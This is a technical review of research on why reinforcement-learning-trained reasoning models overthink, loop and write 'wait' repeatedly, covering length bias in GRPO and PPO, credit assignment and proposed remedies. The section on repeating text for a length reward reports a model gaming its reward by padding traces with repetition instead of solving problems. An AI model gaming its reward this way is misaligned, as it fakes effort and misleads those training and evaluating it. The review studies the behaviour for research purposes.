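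DeepSeek did remove one possible constraint on response length. An older method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), usually penalizes the model at every token for drifting away from a reference model. These penalties add up over a response, so DeepSeek argues that they may implicitly discourage long responses. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead of the reward. DeepSeek also gave it a small weight and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move far from its base model.

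### Dividing by length

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified the length bias in GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. GRPO computes an advantage for each response, *A* = (*r* − mean)/SD, where *r* is the response's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards for all responses in the group, which answer the same question. If four of eight responses are right, each right one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Ignoring a rule that limits the size of updates, the loss gives every token in a response of length *L* a weight of *A*/*L*. Training makes a token more probable in that context if its weight is positive and less probable if it is negative.

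Suppose two of the wrong answers are 100 and 1,000 tokens long. The table compares the original loss with one that divides by a constant, here 1,000:

| | Wrong answer, 100 tokens | Wrong answer, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Weight per token, original loss | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Weight of the whole answer, original loss | −1 | −1 |
| Weight per token, constant divisor | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Weight of the whole answer, constant divisor | −0.1 | −1 |

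The original loss penalizes each token of the long answer only a tenth as much. This affects length if, for example, the model has made a fatal mistake by token 100 and is equally likely to stop there or continue to token 1,000. Both answers will be wrong, but the original loss penalizes the choice to stop ten times as much as the choice to continue, so continuing becomes more likely. With a constant divisor, the two penalties are equal and cancel on average. When both answers are right, the original loss rewards the choice to stop more, so stopping becomes more likely.

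Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer response increases the numerator as well as the denominator, because the loss sums over more tokens. This is true of the whole response, which has a total weight of −1 at either length. But the choice between stopping and continuing occurs at one token, and that token's weight depends on the response's length.

Other papers describe a bias in the same direction. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that GRPO favours shorter outputs when the training uses only right answers and longer ones when it uses only wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) tested a related method that also spreads the score evenly over the tokens. It found that outputs were longer when training included wrong answers than when it used only right ones.

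The size of the effect is more doubtful. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance, but matters more in GSPO, a later variant. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so if long and short responses were equally likely to be right, the pushes toward longer wrong answers and shorter right ones would cancel. The bias therefore affects training mainly when the text so far already makes success or failure likely, and it teaches the model to keep writing when it is likely to fail and to finish when it is likely to succeed.

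To test the correction, Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They compared GRPO with a version called Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by length. Under both, responses became longer as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept growing after the reward gains slowed, but Dr. GRPO prevented this runaway growth. It also made wrong answers to test problems substantially shorter while maintaining accuracy. However, Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, which changes how much each question counts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by length. Since responses grew at first even without the length bias, something else must also have lengthened them.

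Wrong answers can be longer for reasons unrelated to the loss. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that a small Qwen3 model trained with GRPO wrote much longer wrong answers than right ones, as the bias predicts. But harder questions tend to require more reasoning and also produce more errors. Liu and colleagues offer this explanation for the lengths they measured in R1-Zero and its base model on 500 mathematics questions:

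| Average length in characters | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong answers | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

R1-Zero's right and wrong answers both became about eight times longer during training. If the length bias had caused most of this growth, wrong answers should have grown much more than right ones. The comparison is rough because R1-Zero solved many questions that its base model failed, so the right and wrong groups contain different questions before and after training. Still, it doesn't suggest that the division by length was the main cause.

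The bias explains overthinking on easy problems even less well. If a model answers 2 + 3 correctly every time, every response gets an advantage of zero, so GRPO gives no signal about length. If the model occasionally fails, dividing by length favours shorter correct answers. The correction that Liu and colleagues present as a remedy for overthinking shortened wrong answers, whereas the response containing thirteen solutions to 2 + 3 was correct.

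### The same effect in PPO

PPO uses a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward at each point in the response. The difference between successive predictions shows whether the latest token made success seem more or less likely. At the last token, the difference is *R* = *r* − *V*, the actual reward minus the last prediction. A token's advantage is the sum of its own difference and all later ones, each multiplied by λ once for each token of distance. With the common setting λ = 0.95, *R* adds 36% of its value to the advantage of a token twenty positions before the end, and less than 1% a hundred positions before the end.

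Fatemi and colleagues add up these advantages over a response of *T* tokens. The final surprise enters the sum with a total weight of 1 + λ + λ² + …, which approaches 1/(1 − λ), or 20 when λ is 0.95. They then average over the response, so the loss is approximately

−*R*/(*T*(1 − λ)).

For a wrong answer with *R* = −0.5, this is 0.1 at 100 tokens and 0.01 at 1,000. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer responses when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive.

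The dependence on length comes entirely from the averaging. Without the division by *T*, the main term would be −*R*/(1 − λ) at any length. The theorem therefore describes much the same bias as in GRPO. PPO's objective doesn't include this division, but Liu and colleagues found it in all five open-source implementations they examined. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where averaging over tokens is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

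The theorem also includes an error term of up to about ε/(1 − λ), where ε is the largest possible change in the value model's prediction from one token to the next. For a 1,000-token response with *R* = −0.5, the length term is certain to exceed this error only if predictions change by less than 0.0005 per token. Reasoning traces are often much longer than 1,000 tokens, so the theorem guarantees little about them.

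To test their account, Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four olympiad problems that it never solved, and every response earned the same reward of −0.5. Responses became longer as the loss fell, which the researchers take as direct evidence that minimizing the loss drives length. But when the reward is constant and negative, the formula gives longer responses a lower loss whatever made them longer, so the correlation is weak evidence for this. The increase in length is more informative because no response earned more than any other, so the model cannot have learned that longer reasoning worked better.

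GRPO had the opposite effect when the same model was trained on four unsolvable problems, with responses shrinking to fewer than 80 tokens. All the advantages were zero, so only the penalty for diverging from the reference model remained. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that this penalty is smaller for shorter responses. On problems the model solved between 16% and 38% of the time, responses became shorter under both methods as accuracy rose. An outcome reward can therefore go with longer or shorter reasoning, depending on the algorithm and how often the model succeeds.

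Fatemi and colleagues make a second argument about GRPO that doesn't rely on the division by length. When a response is wrong, lowering the probability of its end marker reduces the loss, so training should make the model less likely to stop. However, this argument considers only the end marker, and lowering the probability of any other token in the response also reduces the loss. Longer wrong answers contain tokens where the model continued instead of stopping, and training makes continuing at those points less likely, which pushes in the opposite direction.

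### One score for the whole trace

In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that applies directly to correct answers. They mark the first sentence at which a program can extract the correct answer from the trace, because reasoning after that point may be unnecessary. GRPO gives every token in the trace the same advantage, which is called credit broadcasting. If a response reaches the answer at token 200 and checks it until token 500, each token of the checking gets as much credit as each token of the solution.

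Wei and colleagues caution that broadcasting does not reinforce every later token. Their derivation simplifies GRPO, and they expect extra checking to grow only when it is associated with success. In their own training run, successful responses did repeat their answer more often than unsuccessful ones to the same question.

Even this correlation may not be enough. Suppose the model has found the right answer and checks again 80% of the time. If it will be right whether it stops or checks, both choices earn the same positive advantage. Each sampled check then makes checking more likely, and each sampled stop makes stopping more likely. Checks are sampled four times as often, but an update changes a choice less when that choice is already probable. In the simplest case, with two options, each sampled check raises the score for checking by an amount proportional to 0.2, and each sampled stop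 lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.8, so the average change is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

Stopping after finding the right answer gets the same credit as checking it further, so the training pushes towards each cancel. If the loss also divides by length, stopping at token 200 receives more weight per token than checking until token 500, so the average change favours stopping. Successful traces may contain more checking because a model that has found an answer has something to check. That would produce a correlation between checking and success even if the reward didn't favour more checking.

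Broadcasting can still increase useless checking in two ways. With only a few responses per question, the pushes do not cancel exactly, so a habit can become more common by chance. More importantly, checking sometimes corrects a wrong answer, and those checks receive a genuine advantage. A model that can't reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones may then learn to check both. In Wei and colleagues' run, words associated with checking became more common both before and after the first correct answer, which is consistent with this explanation.

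### A theorem about endless reasoning

Zhai and colleagues claim to prove that overthinking is optimal under an outcome reward. In their model, solving a problem takes *K* successful advances. At each step, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) can advance, idle or stop. An advance succeeds with probability *p*. Idling represents redundant checking and restating, and makes no progress. The reward is 1 if the policy has at least *K* successes when it stops, and 0 otherwise. According to their theorem, no policy with a finite expected length is optimal.

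A simple counterexample is a policy that advances until it has *K* successes and then stops. Each success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so *K* successes take *K*/*p*. With *K* = 3 and *p* = 0.5, this is six attempts, plus one step to stop. The policy always succeeds, so its expected reward is 1, the maximum. It is therefore optimal and has a finite expected length.

Zhai and colleagues start from any policy π with a finite expected length and construct a better one, π′. Whenever π would stop with too few successes, π′ keeps advancing until it has enough. They correctly show that π′ succeeds with certainty. They then argue that π cannot, because the number of successes in its *M* attempts follows a binomial distribution, so all of them fail with probability at least (1 − *p*)^*M*.

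This step is valid only if the decision to stop does not depend on the successes. For example, if *K* = 1 and a policy stops after its first success, three attempts must be two failures followed by a success. The chance that all three failed is therefore zero, but the binomial formula would give one in eight for *p* = 0.5.

The proof constructs a policy, π′, of the kind that the theorem rules out. If π stops immediately, π′ is exactly the policy in the counterexample. In general, π′ needs at most *K*/*p* more attempts on average than π, so its expected length is finite whenever π's is.

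A weaker result survives if the policy cannot observe whether its advances succeeded. It then has to decide when to stop without this information, and the binomial step is valid. With *K* = 3 and *p* = 0.5, the chance of success depends on the number of attempts:

| Attempts before stopping | Chance of success | Gain from one more attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 18.8 points |
| 6 | 65.6% | 11.7 points |
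| 10 | 94.5% | 2.2 points |
| 20 | 99.98% | 0.009 points |

Another attempt always raises the chance of success, so there is no optimal stopping point. But after twenty attempts, the gain is less than one extra success per 10,000 problems, which would be hard to detect in training with 16 responses per question. Real models are somewhere in between, since they can often, but not always, tell whether they have solved a problem. The idealized model also assumes that progress is permanent, but Caldarella and colleagues found that real models sometimes abandon a correct answer, so longer reasoning can reduce the chance of success.

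When the policy can observe its successes, it gets the same reward whether it stops right after the last necessary one or idles for a thousand more steps. A very small penalty for length would make the shorter policy score higher. With a penalty of 0.001 per step, the seven-step policy in the counterexample scores 0.993 on average, and the same policy with 30 idle steps added scores 0.963.

Zhai and colleagues extend their theorem to distillation, arguing that students inherit an unbounded expected length from teachers trained with such rewards. This extension fails because the theorem does. A student may copy its teacher's long traces, but Zhai and colleagues don't show that the teacher had to write them. They also conclude that any remedy must make the reward depend on length, although Fatemi and colleagues shortened responses without doing so.

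### The token limit

A loop that runs to the token limit loses the model its reward, whereas extra checking does not. If 12 of 16 responses to a question are right and the other four loop, GRPO gives each right response an advantage of +0.58 and each loop −1.73. Training should therefore make these loops less likely. Some developers make the penalty explicit. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives responses that exceed the limit a reward of −1, which is lower than the reward for a wrong answer. In their PPO experiments, Fatemi and colleagues gave −1 for a response with no final answer in the required format and −0.5 for a wrong answer.

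Extra checking doesn't lower the reward as long as the model finishes within the token limit. The 901 tokens that QwQ-32B-Preview wrote about 2 + 3 would have used less than 3% of the 32,768 tokens that R1-Zero could initially write in training. The limit puts almost no pressure on the model to shorten long answers to short problems, but it does restrain the longest traces. R1-Zero's responses became longer as soon as DeepSeek raised it.

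GRPO's length bias could weaken the penalty on loops. In a looping response of 32,768 tokens with an advantage of −1.73, each token gets a weight of about −0.00005, compared with −0.0017 in a 1,000-token wrong answer with the same advantage. An update also barely changes the probability of most tokens in the loop, because it is already close to 1. The model would have to learn mainly from the few choices that led into the loop, and dividing by length makes their weight very small. A constant divisor would give these choices the same weight as tokens in the shorter answer.

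GRPO also cannot discourage loops on questions where every response fails, because all the advantages are then zero. Loops on the hardest problems could therefore persist through training even though they never earn a reward. This would help explain why some loops remain, but not why a model began to loop.

### Habits that the reward leaves alone

An outcome reward that ignores length can make a model's responses shorter or longer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, plain GRPO reduced responses to almost nothing because the model could earn the reward with brief answers and no reasoning. R1-Zero's responses became much longer under a reward that also ignored length. The difference probably depends on whether reasoning helps with the task and on what the model already tends to write.

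Before any reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-V3-Base already had some of the habits that later became prominent in R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues gave it 500 mathematics questions. In one response, about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." In another, it wrote "Aha!" and applied a trigonometric identity. The wording of these self-checks varied between base model families. Qwen2.5 models often wrote "check again" or "re-evaluate", while Llama models tended to write "think again". Liu and colleagues suspect that differences in pretraining data caused this variation.

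Training increased self-reflection, which was more frequent in R1-Zero than in its base model. To see whether it helped, Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared those with and without self-reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. This does not show that reflection was useless on those questions, because a model may reflect more when it is already having difficulty. But the result is consistent with training strengthening an inherited habit because it helps on some problems, and the model then also applying it to problems where it does not affect the reward.

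## Training runs that observe or change the behaviour

If reinforcement learning only strengthens habits a model already has, those habits should be visible before that training starts. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, Shah, Rushton and colleagues (2025) looked for them in 40 checkpoints (copies saved during pretraining) of the open OLMo-2 models. They took correct solutions to problems in mathematics, programming, logic and general knowledge and planted a small error in each that led to a wrong answer, for example by changing an arithmetic operation or leaving out the last step. They then added "Wait," and had the model continue. In a harder version, they gave the model its own flawed solutions to questions that every checkpoint of that size had got wrong.

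Six test sets and 40 checkpoints gave 240 combinations. The models recovered from a planted error at least once in 231 of them, and from an error of their own in 154. This is a weak test, because a single recovery is enough and one test set contains 9,070 flawed solutions. The trend is more informative. With planted errors, accuracy rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of pretraining compute (average correlation 0.76). With the models' own errors, the correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.69.

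The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, could already continue "Wait," with "42.6 is not a whole number" after about 1% of its pretraining, but the researchers had supplied the "Wait,". Without it, later checkpoints still recovered more often than earlier ones, mostly by giving the right answer without mentioning the error. Accuracy rose greatly when the researchers supplied "Wait, I made a mistake" instead. With only "Wait,", a model did about as well as with the explicit admission when it went on to acknowledge an error, and otherwise about as well as with no prompt.

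This shows that a base model can use an interruption, but not that it tends to interrupt itself. Another of their measurements suggests that it usually doesn't. After a flawed solution to a grade-school problem, the models generally gave the matching wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, although the gap narrowed during pretraining. A base model's default is to continue in line with the preceding text, which would help sustain a loop but make a "wait" spiral less likely.

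### Where "wait" comes from

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, measured how often models write "wait" without prompting. They sampled answers to MATH500 problems from 120 models and checkpoints and counted occurrences per 1,000 tokens, which corrects for the growth in length that complicates DeepSeek's counts for R1-Zero. The finished OLMo-2 base model with 7 billion parameters wrote "wait" only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens. Its successor, OLMo-3, was quite different:

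| Model | Training | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before / after | MATH500 accuracy, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | Mid-training | 0.04 / 4.03 | 0.1% / 35.7% |
| OLMo-3 7B | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 5.07 / 12.68 | 52.3% / 84.9% |
| MiMo-7B | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 4.95 / 6.62 | 65.8% / 76.4% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 0 / under 0.01 | 10.8% / 91.4% |
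| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning on the base model | under 0.01 / 0.29 | 71.2% / 79.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation of traces | under 0.01 / 3.25 | 35.8% / 89.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Imitation of traces | 0 / 1.56 | 82.0% / 93.0% |

Mid-training is a late stage of pretraining on a smaller, selected body of text. For OLMo-3, this text included reasoning traces, and "wait" became about a hundred times more frequent during that stage.

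Reinforcement learning alone rarely made models start using the word "wait". Kou and colleagues examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning from base models that hardly used it. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 still wrote "wait" less than once per 20,000 tokens. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B wrote it four times in 2.4 million tokens. Part of that model's accuracy gain is an artefact, because its base model scored poorly with the test prompt, but the other runs show the same pattern. The models did not use phrases such as "hmm" or "hold on" instead. By contrast, 13 of 14 models trained to imitate reasoning traces started using "wait" when their base models had not.

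The one exception among the 18, General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B, started from a base model that wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. Reinforcement learning made the word more than a hundred times as frequent, though still much rarer than in models trained to imitate traces. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in the base model, whose pretraining included synthetic data and texts about reasoning. R1-Zero may be a similar case. Liu and colleagues found "wait" in its base model's answers, but DeepSeek reports that the word was almost absent when R1-Zero's training began.

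OLMo-3 had the habit before any reinforcement learning, so in that sense its reasoning versions inherited it. But the base model seems to have learned it from reasoning traces rather than ordinary human writing. When developers include such traces in pretraining, it is hard to distinguish a base model that inherits habits from its corpus from a student that imitates traces. The comparison also shows only the stage of training at which the word appeared, and the mid-training data differed from the earlier data in other ways.

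Some reinforcement learning runs made the word "wait" much more frequent in models that already used it often. One OLMo-3 solution contained it 36 times, including "Wait, but hold on." and "Wait, 2 is 2/1." The rise was largest on easy problems, with the rate going from 4.62 to 17.10 on GSM8K's grade-school problems and from 5.03 to 7.37 on the 2024 AIME. This resembles overthinking, since easy problems benefit least from extra doubt. But the effect depends on the training recipe. GRPO without a penalty for drifting from the reference model did not cause this increase when it started from the same base model, and another GRPO run removed the word from a model that had learned it by imitation.

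### Whether the word means anything

How often a model writes "wait" is weak evidence of whether it is checking anything. Liu and colleagues found that answers with self-reflection were often no more accurate than answers without it. Conversely, *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce R1-Zero's training in which the model learned complex self-correction without R1-Zero's conversational "Wait, wait" style.

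Kou and colleagues therefore tested whether a model writes "wait" and similar words in response to errors. They gave it several correct steps, or the same steps with one arithmetic error, and recorded whether it wrote such a word within the next two sentences. The hit rate is how often it did so after an error, and the false-alarm rate is how often it did so without one. Sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A second measure is *c* = −½[*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)], and a lower value means that the model writes these words more readily.

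They found that reinforcement learning made OLMo-3's alarm better at telling errors from correct steps, but also more likely to go off. Training can therefore improve self-correction while causing more needless doubt. For example, if the hit rate rose from 30% to 70% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 30%, *d′* would rise from 0.76 to 1.05, so the word would separate errors from correct steps better. But *c* would fall from 0.90 to 0, and correct steps would trigger three times as many interruptions.

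Kou and colleagues also warn against using a language model to judge whether a passage contains a genuine revision. In their audit, such judgments could reverse the trend that human annotators found. Several of the overthinking studies used automated judges, though mostly for other tasks, such as identifying where one solution ends and the next begins.

### What reinforcement learning amplifies

Knowing exactly what the pretraining data contained makes it easier to see how reinforcement learning selects among habits from pretraining. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on public mathematical texts and up to three sets of worked problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 give solutions as code, in recognizably different styles, while OpenMathInstruct2 gives them in ordinary language. The researchers then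 applied PPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and tracked which format the model used.

In every pretraining mixture the researchers tried, the model soon settled on one format and nearly abandoned the others. It did not always settle on the format it had used most at the start, or on the most accurate one. One small model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, but switched almost entirely to TinyGSM within one pass through the training problems. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model started from a similar split but settled on OpenMathInstruct1, although its TinyGSM answers had been more accurate at the start. Its overall accuracy then fell.

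The dominant format also depended on model size. With all three sets in the mixture, the small model converged on the TinyGSM format, while the large one converged on ordinary language, which had been its rarest format. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, some answers stayed in another format and accuracy was about the same, so the gain didn't require collapsing into a single format.

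Reinforcement learning can evidently make a habit uniform even when the reward ignores it. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM at first mixed two kinds of quotation mark around the comments in its code. During reinforcement learning it settled on one kind, although the choice should not affect the answer. Perhaps that kind happened to accompany successful answers, or chance fluctuations built up.

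A habit of repeated checking could spread in the same way. If the pretraining data contains some self-interrupting traces, and these lead to correct answers more often than other styles, reinforcement learning could make the whole style more common, including its useless parts. OLMo-3 fits this description. But Zhao and colleagues tracked mutually exclusive formats, whereas a model can add "wait" to almost any solution. They did not study reflection or loops, and their largest model was much smaller than the reasoning models people use.

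Wei and colleagues tracked how a model checked its work during a training run that started from Qwen3-4B-Base, with rewards only for a correct answer and the right format. Its responses to one problem show a useful change followed by a useless one. In the problem, a woman walks nine kilometres and stops for coffee, and the model has to find the total time in minutes. Early in training, it worked out 3 hours and 24 minutes but failed to convert this correctly. Later it gave the correct answer, 204 minutes. Later still, it gave 204, started a separate verification, and then gave 204 again.

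Checking words became more common during the run, but Wei and colleagues describe the figures as counts, so longer traces may explain part of the rise. The start of training is more revealing, because successful answers already repeated their result slightly more often than unsuccessful ones. Reinforcement learning can't have created that difference, though it may have enlarged it.

General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B started from the same base model, which almost never writes "wait". Checking an answer twice therefore doesn't require the self-interrupting style of R1 or QwQ. Reinforcement learning may increase overthinking in many models but produce "wait" spirals mainly in those that learned to write such words in earlier training.

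Imitation alone, without any reward, can teach a model how long to reflect as well as which words to use. *First Try Matters* (2025) describes six training sets with the same total number of tokens, made from the same kind of reasoning traces, cut so that each trace contained between one and six reflections. Students trained on traces with six reflections wrote, on average, 5,636 more tokens of reflection per answer than students trained on traces with one, and they were also more accurate. Counting loops in the answers from all six groups of students would partly test whether frequent restatements in the training text make looping more likely.

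### Repeating text to earn a length reward

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) provides the most direct evidence that a reward can produce repetition. Yeo, Tong and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, then trained both with PPO. They started with an outcome reward of 1 for a correct answer and no term for length.

Both models wrote longer and longer traces until many no longer fitted into the context window of about 16,000 tokens. Accuracy then fell, at times almost to zero. The share of traces that exceeded the window levelled off before it reached 100%, presumably because those traces earned no reward. This limited the growth only after accuracy had fallen, which weakens the argument that an outcome reward will simply train endless traces away. PPO's length bias may have contributed to the growth. The share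 of traces that exceeded the window doesn't show whether they grew through real exploration, repeated checking or loops.

To control response length, Yeo and colleagues introduced a reward that varies with length along a cosine curve. Correct answers always score higher than wrong ones, and short correct answers score higher than long correct ones. Among wrong answers, long ones score higher than short ones, which was meant to make the model think longer when it was likely to fail. A response that reaches the length limit gets a separate penalty. The reward made length and accuracy more stable and improved results on other tests.

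With enough training, however, the model learned to get around it by repeating text on hard questions to lengthen its traces, instead of working on the problem. Suppose that a very short wrong answer scores −1, a wrong answer just below the length limit scores nearly 0, and a response that hits the limit scores −1. A model that cannot solve the problem can then gain almost a full point by making its response longer, and repetition is the easiest way to do that. It still has to stop before the limit, because an endless loop would score −1.

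The reward therefore encouraged repetition that ends, unlike the loops users complain about. As repetition increased, the word "alternatively" became rarer. Yeo and colleagues used the word to measure how often the model tried another approach, but it is also typical of a "wait" spiral. Under this reward, repetition rose while self-interruption fell. The edits to Gemma 4's neurons also separated the two, but in the other direction.

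Their remedy, a penalty for repeated sequences of words, worked best when it applied to the repeated tokens themselves rather than to the score of the whole trace. A deduction from the whole trace also lowers the credit for any sound reasoning before the repetition.

Traces grew explosively in length when longer correct answers earned more than shorter ones. They also became longer when the reward for a correct answer was lower relative to the reward for a wrong one. Yeo and colleagues interpret this second effect as learned risk aversion, with the model continuing to reason until it is confident enough for an answer to be worth giving. If they are right, a model could overcheck easy problems because its reward has made it too cautious about answering.

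Yeo and colleagues' experiment shows that a length-dependent reward can create a form of repetition. It doesn't show that such a reward caused the loops in R1 or QwQ, since DeepSeek's published reward had no length bonus and Yeo and colleagues' models had already learned from QwQ's traces. They also found that reinforcement learning raised accuracy on MATH500 by more than three points in models that had first imitated long traces, but made almost no difference in models that had first imitated short solutions.

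### Removing the checks after the answer

Other researchers have tried to train overthinking away. Wei and colleagues' method, dynamic rollout editing, targets the text after the first correct answer. For each sampled trace, a program finds the earliest point where the model, when prompted for a final answer, gives the correct one and closes its reasoning. The program deletes the reasoning after that point, inserts the answer and has the model write a new final response. If this response is also correct, the program adds the edited trace to the group that GRPO compares, alongside the original. The edited trace scores 1, a correct original scores 0, and a wrong original scores −1.

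If all four sampled answers to an easy question are correct, ordinary GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, however much useless checking it contains, so the model gets no signal to check less. If editing succeeds for all four, the group contains four edited traces that score 1 and four originals that score 0, so each edited trace gets an advantage of +1 and each original gets −1. The original's loss excludes the part that the two traces share, so training does not penalize the reasoning that solved the problem.

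Wei and colleagues applied the method to three finished Qwen3 reasoning models. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens and the average accuracy across three years of the AIME, GPQA and a programming test:

| | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17,407 / 71.8% | 13,609 / 63.6% | 14,572 / 80.8% |
| GRPO | 16,739 / 71.5% | 13,365 / 63.2% | 13,238 / 78.7% |
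| GRPO with a length penalty | 17,051 / 70.5% | 13,030 / 62.6% | 13,710 / 79.1% |
| Dynamic rollout editing | 12,545 / 72.3% | 10,572 / 63.9% | 10,979 / 79.8% |

Editing shortened the reasoning by 22% to 28%. Accuracy rose slightly in the two smaller models and fell by one point in the largest. On a selection of AIME problems, most of the reduction came after the first correct answer, as intended.

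Further GRPO training with a reward that ignored length made all three models' reasoning slightly shorter, as in some of Fatemi and colleagues' runs. In Wei and colleagues' own run from a base model, checking increased instead, so the starting point seems to matter.

The length penalty shortened the reasoning surprisingly little. Among correct answers to the same question, it added up to 0.5 to the score of the shortest and subtracted up to 0.5 from that of the longest, while wrong answers could only lose points. The penalty compares whole responses, so it doesn't identify which part of a long one was unnecessary. But the comparison between methods also favours editing, because Wei and colleagues stopped the editing run at the first checkpoint whose whole reasoning was shorter than the point at which the original model had typically reached its answer, whereas they ran the GRPO baselines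 for a fixed 100 steps. A stronger penalty or longer training might have shortened the reasoning more.

They did not count loops. The method could help with a loop that begins after a correct answer, because it would cut the loop and rank the edited trace above the original. It would not help a model that loops without ever finding the answer, because there would be nowhere to cut.

### Credit for each part of a trace

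Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, also change which parts of a trace receive credit. Their method, DASH, divides a trace at each point where the model commits to an answer. A part that leads to a correct answer gets a positive advantage, even if the final answer is wrong, and a part that leads to a wrong answer gets a negative one. Each time the model confirms a correct answer, the credit shrinks by a constant factor. With a factor of one half, the first correct answer would earn full credit, the first confirmation half and the second a quarter.

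The main tests used a small NVIDIA Nemotron reasoning model with 4 billion parameters. Its average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems was 55.7% before training, 57.0% after GRPO, 58.1% after Dr. GRPO (the version without the length bias) and 59.5% after Dr. GRPO combined with DASH. On the 2025 AIME, however, Dr. GRPO alone scored 50.3%, compared with 47.5% for the combination. Training with a bonus for short correct answers gave an average of 56.9% and lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME below the original model's.

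Compared with Dr. GRPO alone, DASH changed response length by only 0.03%, but it reduced expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "hmm" from 0.61 to 0.53 per 100 tokens. Announcements of a new approach, including "alternatively", fell from 1.80 to 1.07 per trace, while statements that something was impossible or contradictory rose by 13%. Lee and colleagues interpret these statements as useful error detection, though on the 2025 AIME they rose while accuracy fell. Still, the result shows that changing how credit is assigned can reduce self-interruption without changing response length, so self-interruption isn't simply a by-product of writing more.

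Lee and colleagues' examples include a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, which OpenThinker3-1.5B also got stuck on. The original Nemotron model found the correct answer, 279, then kept verifying it until it ran out of tokens. After training with DASH, it checked the answer and stopped. Ordinary GRPO would make the correct solution in the failed trace less likely, along with the pointless verification. DASH could plausibly reduce both overthinking and endless output, but Lee and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate this effect. They also report less repetition overall, but give figures only for the other signals.

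Only two sets of loop counts can be compared with these results, and they disagree. Phi-4-reasoning-plus looped about as often as its predecessor despite penalties on length and repetition. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, scoring each step separately led to fewer loops than using a single score. Scoring individual steps may reduce loops more reliably than penalising the whole response, but the two studies also differ in their models, definitions and training. Neither reports whether loops became rarer per token.

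### What a successful remedy can show

Even a remedy that removed every loop would not prove that the old reward had caused them, because a length penalty or edited traces could also suppress a habit from pretraining. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced repetition in base models that had never received a reward. In a closer example, Kou and colleagues taught a model to write "wait" by having it imitate traces, and reinforcement learning with GRPO then erased the word.

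A remedy shows that the model can do without a habit. If the method changes only one part of the reward, it also shows why the habit persists under further training. Dynamic rollout editing suggests that ordinary GRPO fails to remove redundant checking because it never compares a trace with a shorter version of itself. This explains why overthinking persists, but not how it began.

To find where the behaviour comes from, researchers would have to start several training runs from one base model. One copy would learn to imitate a teacher's traces. A second would learn from an outcome reward alone, with a loss that has no length bias. A third would receive the same reward with the bias left in, and a fourth the same reward with a length penalty. The researchers would save checkpoints throughout and count the numerical loops, statement loops, "wait" spirals and checks after the first correct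 answer in each checkpoint's outputs. They would need to repeat every run with several random seeds, because chance might determine which inherited behaviour appears in the trained model.

The base model is hard to choose because it should be able to solve some of the problems but should not have learned from reasoning traces. OLMo-3's checkpoint before mid-training seems to have been trained on few traces, since it rarely writes "wait", but it solves only 0.1% of MATH500, so an outcome reward would give it almost nothing to learn from. The mid-trained version can solve the problems but has already learned the habit. Qwen2.5 has the right combination of skills and habits, but Qwen has not published its pretraining data. The cleanest solution would be to repeat OLMo-3's mid-training without the reasoning traces while keeping the mathematics.

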